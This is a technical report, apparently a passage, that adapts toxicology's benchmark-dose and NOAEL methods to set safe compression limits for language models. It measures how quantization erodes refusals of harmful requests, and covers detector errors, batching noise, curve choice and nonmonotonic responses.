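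Toxicologists seldom see such flips, because each animal receives only one dose. If a chemical made five rats ill and protected five others that would otherwise have fallen ill, the study would show no effect. Extra risk therefore measures net change. This works well for compression if all harmful answers are equally bad, since the net change then gives the change in total harm. It works less well if some are worse than others, because a new refusal to write an insult does not make up for a lost refusal to explain how to make a poison.

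New failures are the better measure when a developer wants to promise that the compressed build will refuse whatever the original refuses. Churn measures harm less well because it also counts new refusals. It resembles a biomarker, a measurable change in the body that may or may not be harmful. More and colleagues allow benchmark doses for biomarkers, so they refer to "biologically relevant" changes rather than "adverse" ones.

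New failures and churn both include some flips that compression didn't cause. When Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted a server running the same 4-bit NVFP4 build of the 27-billion-parameter model, up to 22 of 2,400 answers changed. Quantizing the model to NVFP4 had changed 136. Restarting the 16-bit model with the llama.cpp program changed none.

Batching can cause more flips than restarting. Servers often process prompts in batches, and the other prompts in a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic for each one. Abbas and colleagues gave SmolLM2-1.7B the same 520 harmful prompts in two different orders, in batches of eight. Between the two orders, the responses to 35 prompts changed between refusal and non-refusal when the model was quantized with LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method, compared with one for the 16-bit original. On a multiple-choice test of six models, rearranging the batches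 changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantizing from 16 to 8 bits did.

The cause appears to be that LLM.int8() rounds the model's activations as well as its weights, which can turn a tiny numerical difference into a different answer. Keeping the activations at 16 bits removed the problem. NF4, which quantizes only the weights, was almost unaffected.

The flips in SmolLM2-1.7B mostly cancelled out, with 15 in one direction and 20 in the other. At 8 bits, its refusal rate rose by 9.2 points in one prompt order and 10.0 in the other. Net change is therefore fairly robust to this noise, but a count of new failures is not. A tester who wants to count new failures should run prompts one at a time, or at least in identical batches, and should run both the original and the build more than once so that flips between identical runs can serve as the control.

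### How much loss is tolerable?

The usual benchmark response (BMR) of 10% extra risk partly reflects how small an effect animal studies can detect. That is no reason to use 10% for compression, because it is easy to test a model on many prompts. About 370 prompts without a single harmful answer would rule out a harmful-answer rate above 1%.

The meaning of 10% extra risk also depends on the endpoint. If the response is failure to refuse, extra risk is the net share of the original model's refusals that the compressed build has lost. The table shows how far the refusal rate could fall.

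| Original refusal rate | At 10% extra risk | At 1% extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.1% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 89.1% |
| 40% | 36.0% | 39.6% |

With a BMR of 10%, the safest model could go from failing to refuse 1% of harmful requests to failing to refuse 10.9%, an elevenfold increase. Few developers would call that a small change. Even 1% extra risk would allow the share to roughly double.

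Severity is a better guide than convention for choosing the benchmark response (BMR). EPA's *Benchmark Dose (BMD) Methods* gives a usual range of 1% to 10%. Under the agency's fuller guidance, "frank" effects, meaning unmistakable harm such as death, can justify a BMR of 5% or less, while early changes that may lead to harm later can justify more than 10%. A model that no longer refuses a harmful request resembles an early change, because its answer may be useless. A correct and detailed answer about making a weapon is closer to a frank effect, so it justifies a much smaller BMR.

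Testers could account for severity by grading the answers. Toxicologists sometimes grade tissue damage as mild, moderate or severe, then fit a curve to the share of animals above a chosen grade. Testers could likewise count only answers that give substantial help with something dangerous. But finer grades are harder to apply consistently. The two people who labelled answers for Abbas and colleagues used four categories, and their agreement score (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.38, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

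The subject of the request also matters. A single refusal rate gives a request for an offensive joke the same weight as one for a nerve agent. A tester could instead set a BMR of 10% for offensive jokes and 1% or less for weapons, if the test has enough prompts of each kind. Fifty prompts about weapons are far too few for a BMR of 1%.

In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% lower than the original on medical conversations overall, but 26.8% lower on emergencies. For Llama-3.1-8B, the drop was larger overall (23.0%) than on emergencies (2.6%). There were only 19 emergencies, and each model graded its own answers. These results are a reason to test severe cases separately, but they do not establish that compression harms those cases most.

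Persistent users are another reason for a small BMR. Suppose the original model answers 1% of attempts to obtain something dangerous and the compressed build answers 2%, an extra risk of about 1%. If a user rephrases the request 50 times and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 40% with the original and 64% with the build. A higher BMR may be reasonable if the model is too weak to give useful help, but the tester would need to show this from the content of its answers.

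A stricter BMR does not always require much more storage. EPA describes studies of lethal doses with curves so steep that the BMDLs for 1%, 5% and 10% were close together. Similarly, Gemma-2-9B's refusals collapsed between a 3-bit and a 2-bit KV cache, so a whole-number limit would be 3 bits with a BMR of either 1% or 10%. The choice matters more where safety declines gradually. In the earlier rough calculation for Qwen2.5-3B, the 4-bit build passed at 10% and failed at 5%. Developers should therefore choose the BMR and explain their reasons before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever value allows them to release the build they want.

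### When the detector's errors change with compression

Even a well-chosen endpoint can give the wrong limit if the tester measures it badly. Many studies detect refusals automatically, either with a second model or by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". Abbas and colleagues show what happens when the detector's error rate changes with compression. Let R₀ and R₁ be the true refusal rates of the original and the build, and M₀ and M₁ the measured rates. The detector recognises a share s of true refusals (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects a share c of other answers (its specificity). Then:

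M₁ − M₀ = (s₀ + c₀ − 1)(R₁ − R₀) + (s₁ − s₀)R₁ − (c₁ − c₀)(1 − R₁)

The first term is the true change multiplied by a number that depends on the detector's accuracy. If the detector works better than chance, this number can shrink the change but not reverse it. The other two terms are zero if the detector is equally accurate on both versions. If it is not, they can make a change appear where there was none, or hide or reverse a real one.

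An invented example shows how this would move a benchmark dose (BMD). The first detector misses 20% of refusals at every compression level. The second misses 20% for the original model, then 22%, 24% and 28% as the bit count falls, perhaps because the compressed models phrase refusals in unfamiliar ways. The third detects every refusal but also labels some other answers as refusals, perhaps because they begin with a warning. It mislabels 0% of these other answers for the original model, then 10%, 20% and 40% as the bit count falls.

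| Version | True refusal rate | Constant misses | Growing misses | Growing false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 90.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 90.0% |
| 6-bit | 88.0% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 89.2% |
| 5-bit | 86.0% | 68.8% | 65.4% | 88.8% |
| 4-bit | 80.0% | 64.0% | 57.6% | 88.0% |
| BMD for 10% extra risk | 4.2 bits | 4.2 bits | 4.9 bits | Not reached |

The BMDs come from linear interpolation between neighbouring builds. If the detector misses the same share of refusals in every build, the limit doesn't change, because every refusal rate falls by the same proportion and the extra risk stays the same. If it misses a larger share as compression increases, the limit is too strict by about 0.7 bits. At 4 bits, the measured refusal rate then falls by 14.4 points, of which 6.4 come from the change in the detector. It is more dangerous if the detector wrongly counts more responses as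 refusals as compression increases, because the measured loss never reaches 10% and the 4-bit build appears safe.

Real detectors can be far less accurate than these. The first keyword detector that Abbas and colleagues tried found only a third of the refusals in a human-labelled sample chosen to include known problem cases. It missed refusals with curly apostrophes and those that began after the first 200 characters. A corrected version found 80%.

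Across the eight models, the corrected detector recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusal at 4 bits. To estimate the true change, the researchers sorted 12,480 answers into four groups by their labels from the keyword detector and a safety classifier, then used human labels on 90 answers to estimate the share of refusals and harmful answers in each group. They estimated that refusal fell by 3.6 points, with detector errors accounting for the other 1.1 or so. Harmful compliance rose by about 2.6 points, and the remaining 1.0 point of lost refusals was harmless answers. A tester who treated the whole recorded fall as harmful answers would overstate the harm by about 80%.

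The estimate of 2.6 points is uncertain because it assumes that, within each group, people would call the same share of answers harmful at 16 and 4 bits. If that share were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, the whole rise would disappear. There are too few human labels to check this, since they are consistent with a share anywhere from 23 points lower to 31 points higher at 4 bits. WildGuard, a more accurate classifier, also found a rise in harmful answers, but of 3.9 points, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

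Automated labels can also understate harm, as Kaya's judge did for Qwen2.5-3B. A tester should have people label some answers at every compression level, without telling them which build each answer came from. Abbas and colleagues suggest focusing on prompts whose outcome changed and labelling both versions' answers. Those labels would show whether the detector's errors change with compression, and the tester could use them to correct the measured rates before fitting a curve.

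## What does the calculation give when only a few compression levels were tested?

Compression studies often test only three or four levels. The earlier benchmark dose (BMD) example also had only three doses, but the share of sick animals rose in clear steps, from 2% to 6%, 18% and 48%. Refusal rates often stay nearly flat and then collapse between two neighbouring compression levels, so the data do very little to determine the shape of a fitted curve.

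Xu and colleagues tested their quantized KV caches on 320 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They did not calculate benchmark doses, so the fits to their data below are this report's own illustration.

### Two answers for DeepSeek-7B

The published results for DeepSeek-7B are percentages, but we can calculate the counts from them. The original model refused 51.9% of 320 requests, or 166. With a 4-bit cache, the model complied with 13.3% of those 166 requests, or 22, and still refused the other 144. It refused 159 requests in total, so the remaining 15 must be requests that the original had answered.

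| KV cache | Requests refused | New failures | New refusals | Net loss | Extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 166 | – | – | – | – |
| 8-bit | 162 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2.4% |
| 4-bit | 159 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 4.2% |
| 3-bit | 105 | 94 | 33 | 61 | 36.7% |
| 2-bit | 53 | 144 | 31 | 113 | 68.1% |

The dose needs a scale. The quantizer divides the range of values for each token into 2ᵇ − 1 equal steps, where b is the number of bits, so a natural choice is the size of one step as a share of the range:

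d = 1 / (2ᵇ − 1)

This gives 0.004 at 8 bits, 0.067 at 4, 0.143 at 3 and 0.333 at 2. The original counts as zero.

For a benchmark response of 10% extra risk, the BMD must lie between 4 and 3 bits. On a log-logistic curve, the log odds of harm rise linearly with the log of the dose. The log odds are −3.12 at 4 bits and −0.54 at 3 bits, and 10% corresponds to −2.20, which is 36% of the way from the 4-bit value to the 3-bit value. The dose 36% of the way between the two levels on the log scale is 0.088, or 3.6 bits.

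The lower confidence bound (the BMDL) depends on how large the true loss at 4 bits could be. The 4-bit build had a net loss of 7 requests, and an extra risk of 10% would be a net loss of about 17. Both versions answered the same requests, so only the flips add uncertainty, and the standard error is about √(22 + 15), or 6.1 requests. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the loss is 7 + 1.645 × 6.1, or about 17, so the BMDL is almost exactly 4.0 bits. One more lost refusal would have moved it above 4. Ignoring the pairing would have raised the standard error to 12.6 requests, and the 4-bit build would have clearly failed.

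Counting new failures gives a stricter answer. If the tester treats the 3.0% of refusals that flipped at 8 bits as background, the extra risk at 4 bits is 10.6% and the BMD is 4.0 bits. The upper limit on that risk is roughly 15%, so the BMDL is somewhere above 4 bits, and the next HarmBench result is at 8 bits.

The 8-bit flips may not be background. Xu and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, and at the settings they repeated, the outcomes were identical across random seeds. If the original model would always give the same outcomes when rerun, the background is zero, and interpolating between 8 and 4 bits puts the BMD at 4.8 bits. Rerunning the 16-bit model on the same requests in different batches would show which background is right.

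### One curve through every level

Interpolation uses only the two compression levels on either side of the answer, while the standard method fits one curve to all the data. For DeepSeek-7B, interpolation gives a BMD of 3.6 bits. The log-logistic curve gives a BMD of 4.0 bits and a BMDL of 4.6 bits, and the Weibull curve gives 4.2 and 4.9.

A log-logistic curve assumes that the log odds rise at a constant rate with log dose. In these data, they rise by 3.4 per unit of log dose between 4 and 3 bits, but by only 1.5 between 3 and 2 bits. The fitted curve therefore predicts 149 refusals at 4 bits, where the study found 159. The fit still passes EPA's goodness-of-fit test, with p = 0.30.

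The dose scale may be the problem. Xu and colleagues also measured the error in the cache, on a smaller set of 63 prompts. Going from 3 to 2 bits multiplies the step size by 2.3 but the typical error (the square root of their mean squared error) by only 1.3, from 0.56 to 0.75. Once the steps are very coarse, most values round to the same few levels, and the error cannot grow much beyond the size of the values. With the measured error as the dose, the two slopes are 4.2 and 4.6, and one curve fits well.

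| Dose scale | Curve | Fit (p) | BMD, 10% extra risk | BMDL, 10% extra risk | BMD, 1% extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | Log-logistic | 0.30 | 4.0 bits | 4.6 bits | 5.9 bits |
| Step size | Weibull | 0.16 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Measured error | Log-logistic | 0.95 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Measured error | Weibull | 0.86 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.7 |

These BMDLs treat each build's results as a separate sample, which probably makes them somewhat too strict. The published totals pair each build with the original but not with the other builds, so they don't show which requests failed at both 4 and 3 bits. A tester with the full results could resample whole requests, keeping each request's five answers together, and refit the curve each time.

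All four fits pass, but a developer who wanted a whole number of bits could read a limit of either 4 or 5 from the table. Changing the dose scale moves the BMDL by 0.6 to 0.8 bits, and changing the curve moves it by 0.1 to 0.3 bits. Measured error is the better scale on physical grounds, but it was favored here partly because it fitted well. A tester should choose the scale, like the benchmark response, before looking at the refusals. If the scale wasn't chosen in advance, 5 bits is the easier limit to defend for DeepSeek-7B.

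A rule of thumb from toxicology would not settle which BMDL to use. Wignall, Shapiro and Wright (2014), in *Standardizing Benchmark Dose Calculations to Improve Science-Based Decisions in Human Health Assessments*, counted BMDLs as "sufficiently close", in EPA's phrase, if the highest was no more than three times the lowest. A threefold difference in step size is about one and a half bits. By that standard, all the BMDLs in the table are sufficiently close, although they lead to different builds.

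### Should the most damaged build count?

A tester might want to leave out the 2-bit build, since it causes most of the disagreement between interpolation and the full fit. Some of the 53 "refusals" at 2 bits may also be gibberish, which would make the curve look flatter than it is. DeepSeek-7B's perplexity rose from 6.9 to more than 94,000 at 2 bits, so it could barely produce language. When Xu and colleagues had people label a sample of answers to check their automatic classifier, they told the labelers to count nonsense as refusal.

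EPA allows assessors to drop the highest dose only if no available curve fits. In one of its examples, 0, 1, 10 and 35 of 50 animals fell ill at 0, 50, 100 and 150 parts per million, respectively, and 30 of 40 fell ill at 250. The chosen curve fitted poorly (p = 0.006) because it could not match the levelling-off at the highest dose. Without that dose, it fitted well (p = 0.54), and the BMDL rose from 46 to 62 parts per million, a less strict limit. EPA warns against dropping a dose to improve a fit that is already adequate, and the DeepSeek fit is adequate by EPA's standard.

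Slob, Moerbeek and colleagues (2005), in *A Statistical Evaluation of Toxicity Study Designs*, call it bad practice to drop high doses to improve the fit at lower ones. They argue that the error could just as easily lie in a low-dose group, and that a curve only has to follow the data, whatever biological mechanisms operate at each dose. Their objection is persuasive when the misfit is the assessor's only evidence, but in a compression study the tester can also read the answers. Counting gibberish separately would correct the 2-bit result without discarding it and show whether the measured-error scale is still needed.

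### A rise with no data inside it

The Gemma-2-9B data constrain the curve even less. The original model refused 233 of the 320 requests. Of those refusals, 0.9% turned into compliance at 8 bits, 0.4% at 4, 2.6% at 3 and 91.8% at 2. The net loss was 4 refusals at 3 bits and 190 at 2 bits.

The log-logistic and Weibull curves both put the BMD at 2.6 bits. This agreement is misleading, because both curves take their slope from the tiny loss at 3 bits, which could easily be zero. A log-logistic curve three times as steep passes almost as close to every point and puts the BMD at 2.2 bits. EPA suggests that assessors facing such a gap also try a nearly straight line between the two doses. Drawn on the step-size scale, that line puts the BMD at 2.8 bits. No statistical test on these data could distinguish between 2.2 and 2.8 bits.

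The uncertainty about the slope matters little in practice because the BMD falls between 2 and 3 bits on every curve. At 3 bits, there were 6 new failures among 233 refusals, so the true rate of new failures is unlikely to exceed about 5%. The HarmBench results therefore support the same whole-number limit of 3 bits as the earlier NOAEL.

DeepSeek-7B is therefore the harder case, even though its data look better. Its loss at 4 bits is close enough to 10% that the result depends on the slope, and the HarmBench test didn't include any builds between 8 and 4 bits.

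### What toxicologists have learned about study design

Kavlock and colleagues, whose work EPA summarises, simulated studies of harm to unborn animals to find out which designs estimate a BMD well. The narrowest confidence intervals came from studies in which two doses raised the response, one of them to near the benchmark response. With that design, going from 10 to 20 litters per dose brought almost no benefit. The worst results came from studies in which only one dose raised the response, and raised it far above the benchmark, as in the Gemma-2-9B data. DeepSeek-7B resembles a middle group with two clearly raised responses, neither near 10%. Those designs gave usable results but stricter BMDLs.

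Slob and colleagues simulated continuous measurements, such as body weight, and set the benchmark response at a 5% change. They used four true curves: one nearly straight, one that starts flat and then climbs, one that climbs and then levels off, and one that is S-shaped. In one set of simulations, they divided about 80 animals among four, five or six groups and chose the doses using knowledge of the true curve, which no real experimenter has. Precision depended mainly on the total number of animals, and the number of groups made no particular difference.

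With evenly spaced doses, chosen without using the true curve, four groups did badly on the S-shaped curve. In some designs, three of the four doses fell on the flat part and only the top dose showed an effect. The software then fitted a curve that stayed flat until just before the top dose, and so overestimated the BMD, which is the dangerous direction of error. Designs with six or ten smaller groups were less likely to miss the rise. For compression, a four-group design is equivalent to testing at 16, 8, 4 and 2 bits.

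Designs that also included high doses, where effects are larger, did better than designs with every dose close to the BMD, because small effects are hard to tell from noise.

For measurements that vary a lot between animals, spreading the animals across more dose groups raised the risk of detecting no effect of dose. This happened in up to about 30% of the smallest simulated studies. Slob and colleagues suggest six groups as a compromise in such cases. *The benchmark approach applied to a 28-day toxicity study with rhodorsil silane* had already compared a design with seven dose groups against the usual one in real rats, but Slob and colleagues point out that the results of any single experiment apply only to that situation.

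In existing toxicology studies, curve fitting also succeeded more often when there were more dose groups. Wignall and colleagues ran standard software on 880 datasets for 352 chemicals. The software found an acceptable curve for 603 datasets, and for another 66 after the highest dose was dropped. Of the 211 failures, 99 had fewer than three groups, counting the controls.

They also found that the successful datasets had fewer animals per group. This is because the test of fit rejects more curves when groups are large, not because small groups are better. The same would happen with compression data. If DeepSeek-7B had given the same percentages on 1,280 requests, the p-value of the log-logistic fit on the step-size scale would drop from 0.30 to 0.008, and EPA's rule would reject the curve. A tester who adds thousands of prompts but no new compression levels may get very precise results that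 no curve fits.

Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-7B at 6 and 5 bits on the smaller set of 63 prompts, which gives some indication of what extra levels would show. Among the 48 prompts that the original model refused, there were no new failures at 8 or 6 bits, 2 at 5 bits, 4 at 4 bits and 27 at 3 bits. Interpolation puts the BMD for new failures at 3.9 bits, close to the 4.0 from HarmBench. But 2 failures in 48 are compatible with a true rate as high as 12.5%, so we can't conclude from this set that 5 bits is safe. Running the 320 HarmBench requests at 6 and 5 bits would be more useful than any refinement of the curve.

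### What model averaging can and cannot fix

When the data don't show which of several curves is right, the usual response is to average them. *Evaluating marginal likelihood approximations of dose-response relationship models* (Minewaki, Ohigashi and Sozu, 2024) describes the Bayesian version for yes-or-no data. Each curve starts with the same prior probability, 1/8 if there are eight curves. The software multiplies this probability by the curve's marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed counts averaged over all the parameter values that the prior allows. It then rescales the products to add up to 1 and uses them as the weights in the average.

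That average over parameter values is hard to compute, and the three main software packages approximate it in different ways, so two assessors using different packages can get different BMDs from the same data, curves and priors. Minewaki, Ohigashi and Sozu compared five approximations on four real datasets. Bridge sampling came closest to the correct values for all four, while two other methods were far off for some datasets.

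Priors matter most when the data don't determine the slope well. In ToxicR, a package from US government agencies, the default prior for the slope of the log-logistic curve has a median of 2 and puts less than 1% of its probability above 6.6, the slope fitted to Gemma-2-9B. That prior may be reasonable for chemicals, but if refusal collapsed suddenly, it would make the fitted curve more gradual, perhaps much more gradual in a small test. The resulting limit would be stricter, but for reasons unrelated to language models. Another package, BBMD, treats all slopes from 0 to 15 as equally likely by default, so its prior would affect the curve much less.

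Aerts, Wheeler and Cortiñas Abrahantes warn in *An extended and unified modeling framework for benchmark dose estimation* that the result depends heavily on which curves go into the average. For compression, it also depends on the dose scale. Averaging the two step-size fits for DeepSeek-7B would give the log-logistic curve about 66% of the weight and the Weibull curve 34%, for a BMD of about 4.1 bits. The measured-error scale gives 3.6 bits, but this average would not reflect that because it includes only step-size fits.

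### Limits below the lowest dose

Suppose the developer wants a benchmark response of 1% instead of 10%, because some of the requests are about weapons. The BMD could then be anywhere from 4.4 to 6.6 bits, depending on the dose scale and the curve (last column of the DeepSeek table). The HarmBench results cannot narrow this range, because even at 8 bits they are compatible with a true net loss of nearly 5%.

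Toxicologists have the same difficulty when they work below their observed responses. EPA recommends against modelling if the observed responses are far above the benchmark, and says the best solution is to collect data in the missing range. Wignall and colleagues set their software to issue a warning when the BMD or BMDL was less than a third of the lowest dose tested. About 40% of their successful datasets had a warning of some kind, and 64% of the warnings were of this type. In those cases the median BMD was a fifth of the lowest dose.

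For some carcinogens, EPA stops relying on the fitted curve and draws a straight line from the BMDL to zero. In EPA's example of dibromochloromethane, 6, 10 and 19 mice in groups of about 50 developed liver tumours as the dose rose from zero. After conversion to human doses, the BMDL for 10% extra risk was 1.20 mg per kg of body weight per day. The slope of the line is 0.1/1.20, or 0.083 for each mg per kg per day, so an extra risk of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to about 0.00012 mg per kg per day. The method assumes that halving a small dose halves the risk and that every dose above zero carries some risk. If the way a chemical causes cancer suggests otherwise, EPA uses a nonlinear method.

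For DeepSeek-7B, a line from a BMDL of 4.0 bits would reach 1% extra risk at a tenth of the dose, or 7.2 bits. A line from a BMDL of 4.6 bits would reach it at 7.9 bits. Both round up to a limit of 8 bits. For a risk of 0.1%, the limit would be 10.6 bits or more, which would rule out every common form of quantization.

There is some reason to expect a straight line for flips. If rounding acts like random noise, it mostly flips requests on which the model was nearly undecided. Doubling a small amount of noise then doubles the range of requests close enough to flip, so it roughly doubles the number of flips. The argument is weaker for the net loss, because flips in opposite directions can cancel.

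The better argument against linear extrapolation is that it is unnecessary for compression. EPA extrapolates linearly because no affordable experiment could detect one extra tumour in 100,000 mice. A developer who cares about a 1% loss can measure it directly by testing the 8-bit and 6-bit builds on several thousand requests. Linear extrapolation is useful mainly for setting a temporary limit until someone runs that test.

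### Adding levels between the whole numbers

A toxicologist can choose any dose. Compression levels can also fall between whole numbers of bits, and some of these intermediate levels are usable in practice.

The simplest way to add a compression level is to change the number of values the quantizer can use. Three bits allow 8 values and four bits allow 16, but the rounding formula doesn't require a power of two. A tester could try 10, 12 and 14 values for DeepSeek-7B, whose interpolated BMD of 3.6 bits corresponds to about 12 values, or 5, 6 and 7 for Gemma-2-9B. These levels would be easy to test because Xu and colleagues simulated most of their quantization by rounding each number and immediately converting it back to 16-bit form. Deploying them is possible but awkward. Five numbers with 12 possible values each have 248,832 combinations, so they can be packed into 18 bits, or 3.6 bits per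 number, but unpacking them takes extra work at every step.

Mixed precision, which gives some layers of the model or some parts of the cache more bits than others, is easier to deploy. But the average number of bits is a poor guide to the damage. When Xu and colleagues kept the first two of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers at 16 bits and the rest at 2, the cache averaged 2.67 bits per number, and the model still complied with 79.2% of the AdvBench requests that the original had refused. That average is above the fitted BMD of 2.6 bits, so anyone who applied the BMD to it would have approved the build.

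Smaller groups had the opposite effect. Using a separate scale for every 64 numbers made a 2-bit cache only about 3% larger and cut new failures from 92.0% to 2.7%. So the build with about 2.1 bits was far safer than the one with 2.67. In another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, keeping the first four layers at 16 bits worked less well than keeping the first two. Mixed builds can fill the gap in a curve only if the tester mixes them by a fixed rule, such as converting layers from 3 to 2 bits in a set order, and limits the claim to builds made by that rule.

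Builds with scaled errors, like those in Kaya's experiments, save no memory, so they are useful only for research. They are still the cleanest way to learn the shape of a dose-response curve, and a tester could scale a cache's rounding error in the same way.

### Many prompts, but only one model

Depending on what the tester wants to claim, a test with 320 requests may not really be larger than a study with 50 rats per group.

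Toxicologists ran into this problem with litters. When they give a chemical to pregnant rats and examine the pups, pups from one litter share a mother, a womb and many genes, so they tend to respond alike. EPA therefore treats the mother as the experimental unit. Suppose a dose group has 10 litters of 12 pups, and the correlation between littermates is 0.3. The variance of the group's response is then larger than it would be for independent pups by a factor known as the design effect:

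1 + (12 − 1) × 0.3 = 4.3

The 120 pups carry about as much information as 28 independent ones. A common correction divides both the number of affected pups and the total by the design effect before fitting the curve. Another fits a beta-binomial model, in which each litter has its own risk and the risks vary around the group's average. EPA warns that the beta-binomial method can give wrong results if the assessor misjudges how litters vary.

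Results for related prompts tend to be correlated, like those for littermates in an animal study. If a set contains ten requests about each of 32 topics, a model that stops refusing one request about phishing will probably stop refusing others. Even if this correlation only doubled the variance (a design effect of 2), the upper limit on DeepSeek-7B's net loss at 4 bits would rise from about 10% to about 13%, and the 4-bit build would fail. A tester can allow for the correlation by resampling whole topics instead of single requests.

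A harder problem is that every answer at a given compression level comes from one build. This is like running the litter experiment with a single mother and her 320 pups in each dose group. The experimenter could measure that litter's response very precisely and still not know whether another litter at the same dose would respond the same way. Adding more pups from the same litter would not help, nor would examining the same pups twice. Repeating a test of the same build with a new random seed is like examining the same pups twice, so it does not show whether another build at that level would respond the same way.

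How much this matters depends on the claim. If the claim is about one particular build, such as DeepSeek-7B with this quantizer at 4 bits, there is no wider population of builds to sample, because the rounding uses no calibration text. The requests are then the right unit of analysis, and the paired calculation that gave a BMDL of 4.0 bits is sound for that claim.

A claim about 4-bit builds in general requires testing several builds. Kaya's six artificial builds of Llama-3.2-3B shifted by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, which suggests a standard deviation between builds of about 5 points after allowing for the limited number of prompts. This figure is only a guide for DeepSeek-7B's 4-bit caches, because Kaya's builds used a different model and had errors in the weights rather than the cache. If the DeepSeek-7B caches varied as much, the upper limit on extra risk for the next such build would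 be about 21%, not 10%. Most of that uncertainty would remain no matter how many requests the tester added.

This variation also affects curve fitting, even when the claim is narrow. Fitting a curve means assuming that each level's result differs from a smooth trend only by chance in the sample of requests. If the builds also differ in other ways, one unusual build can distort the whole curve. Slob and colleagues describe a similar problem in animal studies, where rats in one dose group may share a cage or a feeding time, and the effect of those shared conditions can look like an effect of the dose. They recommend using more dose groups, or several separately handled groups at each dose, so that no single accident dominates the result.

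The quantizer in this example follows a fixed formula, so compressing the model again to the same level would give an identical copy, and the tester has to add levels instead. A tester who already has the results for DeepSeek-7B and can collect 1,280 more answers would learn more from 160 requests at each of eight new levels than from another 320 at each of the four already tested. The new levels are best placed between 6 and 3 bits, where the fitted curves differ.

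## What if refusal rises before it falls?

With its KV cache quantized to 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B refused more harmful requests than the original model did, but at 2 bits it refused far fewer. Toxicologists use the term "nonmonotonic" for a response that changes direction as the dose rises. Such responses are a problem for setting any limit, because the methods described so far rely on the assumption that if one dose tests safe, every lower dose is safe too.

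### Why a reversal threatens a limit

*A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity* (2009) describes an experiment on newborn male rats with DEHP, a chemical that softens plastic. A high dose raised the activity of aromatase, an enzyme that makes oestrogen, in the rats' brains. A dose 100 times lower had no apparent effect, so a standard study would have stopped there and called that dose the NOAEL. These researchers tested lower doses too, and at one 37 times lower still, aromatase activity fell significantly.

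Dividing that NOAEL by the usual factor of 100 would have put the limit only 2.7 times below the dose with the unexpected effect, and nobody would have known the margin was that small. Compression limits have no such factor to provide even that margin.

Where the curve reverses also matters, as Hill, Myers and Vandenberg argue in a review summarised in the Food Packaging Forum's *regulatory relevance of nonmonotonic responses*. The limit can still hold if the curve reverses at doses well above the reference point, but if it reverses below the lowest tested dose, the limit may fall among doses that cause an effect nobody looked for.

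None of the four curves used earlier for yes-or-no data can fall as the dose rises, so a real reversal appears in the fit only as scatter around a rising curve.

### The dispute over hormones

The argument among toxicologists is mostly about endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. Vandenberg, Colborn and colleagues (2012) concluded in *Hormones and Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals* that reversals are "remarkably common" in studies of these chemicals and of natural hormones. They called for fundamental changes in how chemicals are tested, because the effects of low doses cannot be predicted from those of high doses where reversals occur.

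*Non-monotonic dose-response relationships and endocrine disruptors* (Lagarde, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2015) lists several mechanisms that could produce a reversal: receptors that stop responding under heavy stimulation, feedback that suppresses a hormone once there is too much of it, and changes in how the body breaks the chemical down. A chemical may also act on two receptors with opposite effects. The response then rises at low doses, when the chemical binds mainly to the more sensitive receptor, and falls at higher doses, when it also binds to the other.

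EPA was more reassuring in a 2013 draft review. It accepted that reversals happen but considered its existing tests unlikely to miss a hazardous chemical because of them. In 2014 a National Research Council committee criticised the review for not using consistent methods to select and weigh studies, which left its conclusions poorly supported. The committee's criticism did not show that the tests miss such chemicals.

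The German Society of Toxicology's position paper, *Toxicology* (2015), describes the same split. Many scientists believe that endocrine disruptors have thresholds and that ordinary risk assessment works for them. They point to the large body of data on diethylstilbestrol, a potent synthetic oestrogen whose harms increase with the dose.

Bisphenol A, used in some plastics and can linings, became the main test case. According to EFSA's *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023), two rodent studies over several generations found a NOAEL of 5 mg per kg a day for changes in body and organ weight, and EFSA based its 2007 limit on that figure. Critics pointed to effects at much lower doses. *Health Risk Assessment of Dietary Chemical Exposures* (2025), for instance, cites behavioural changes in mice that appeared at low doses but not at higher ones. EFSA suggests that the controversy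 lasted partly because few studies were designed to look for such effects. In 2023 it cut the limit to 0.2 nanograms per kg a day because of changes in the immune cells of mice. The cut vindicated those who wanted lower doses tested, but an effect at a low dose does not by itself show that the response reverses as the dose rises.

The toxicologist Edward Calabrese draws the opposite policy lesson from curves that change direction. In *Challenging Dose-Response Dogma*, he argues for hormesis, the idea that some toxins are beneficial in small amounts, and says that standard models create needless fear and cost. He and the endocrine researchers both reject the assumption that a response moves in only one direction as the dose rises. But a hormetic curve suggests that a limit is too strict, while an endocrine curve suggests that it may be too lax. A developer who sees refusal rise under mild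 compression has to decide which of these readings applies to the compression limit.

### Which reversals count as real?

Lagarde and colleagues proposed a decision tree for judging whether a dose-response curve reverses direction. The assessor excludes poor-quality studies and those with fewer than four groups, counting the controls. If individual results are available, a statistical test for a reversal must reach p < 0.05. Otherwise, the assessor uses a points score adapted from Calabrese's work on hormesis. The assessor awards points for the number of doses before the curve crosses back over the control value, the number that differ significantly from the control, the size of the effect and whether anyone has reproduced it. The last step is to look for a biological mechanism, without which the reversal remains only "suspected".

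More, Benford and colleagues (2021), in *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses*, written for EFSA, start from a stricter set of six questions. A reversal passes only if the answer to every question is no:

- Could it be chance variation around a flat line?
- Could it be chance variation around a curve with one direction?
- Could a single outlying dose group explain it?
- Is the effect in one of the directions smaller than 5%?
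- Is the curve implausibly steep?
- Does it have more, or fewer, than two directions?

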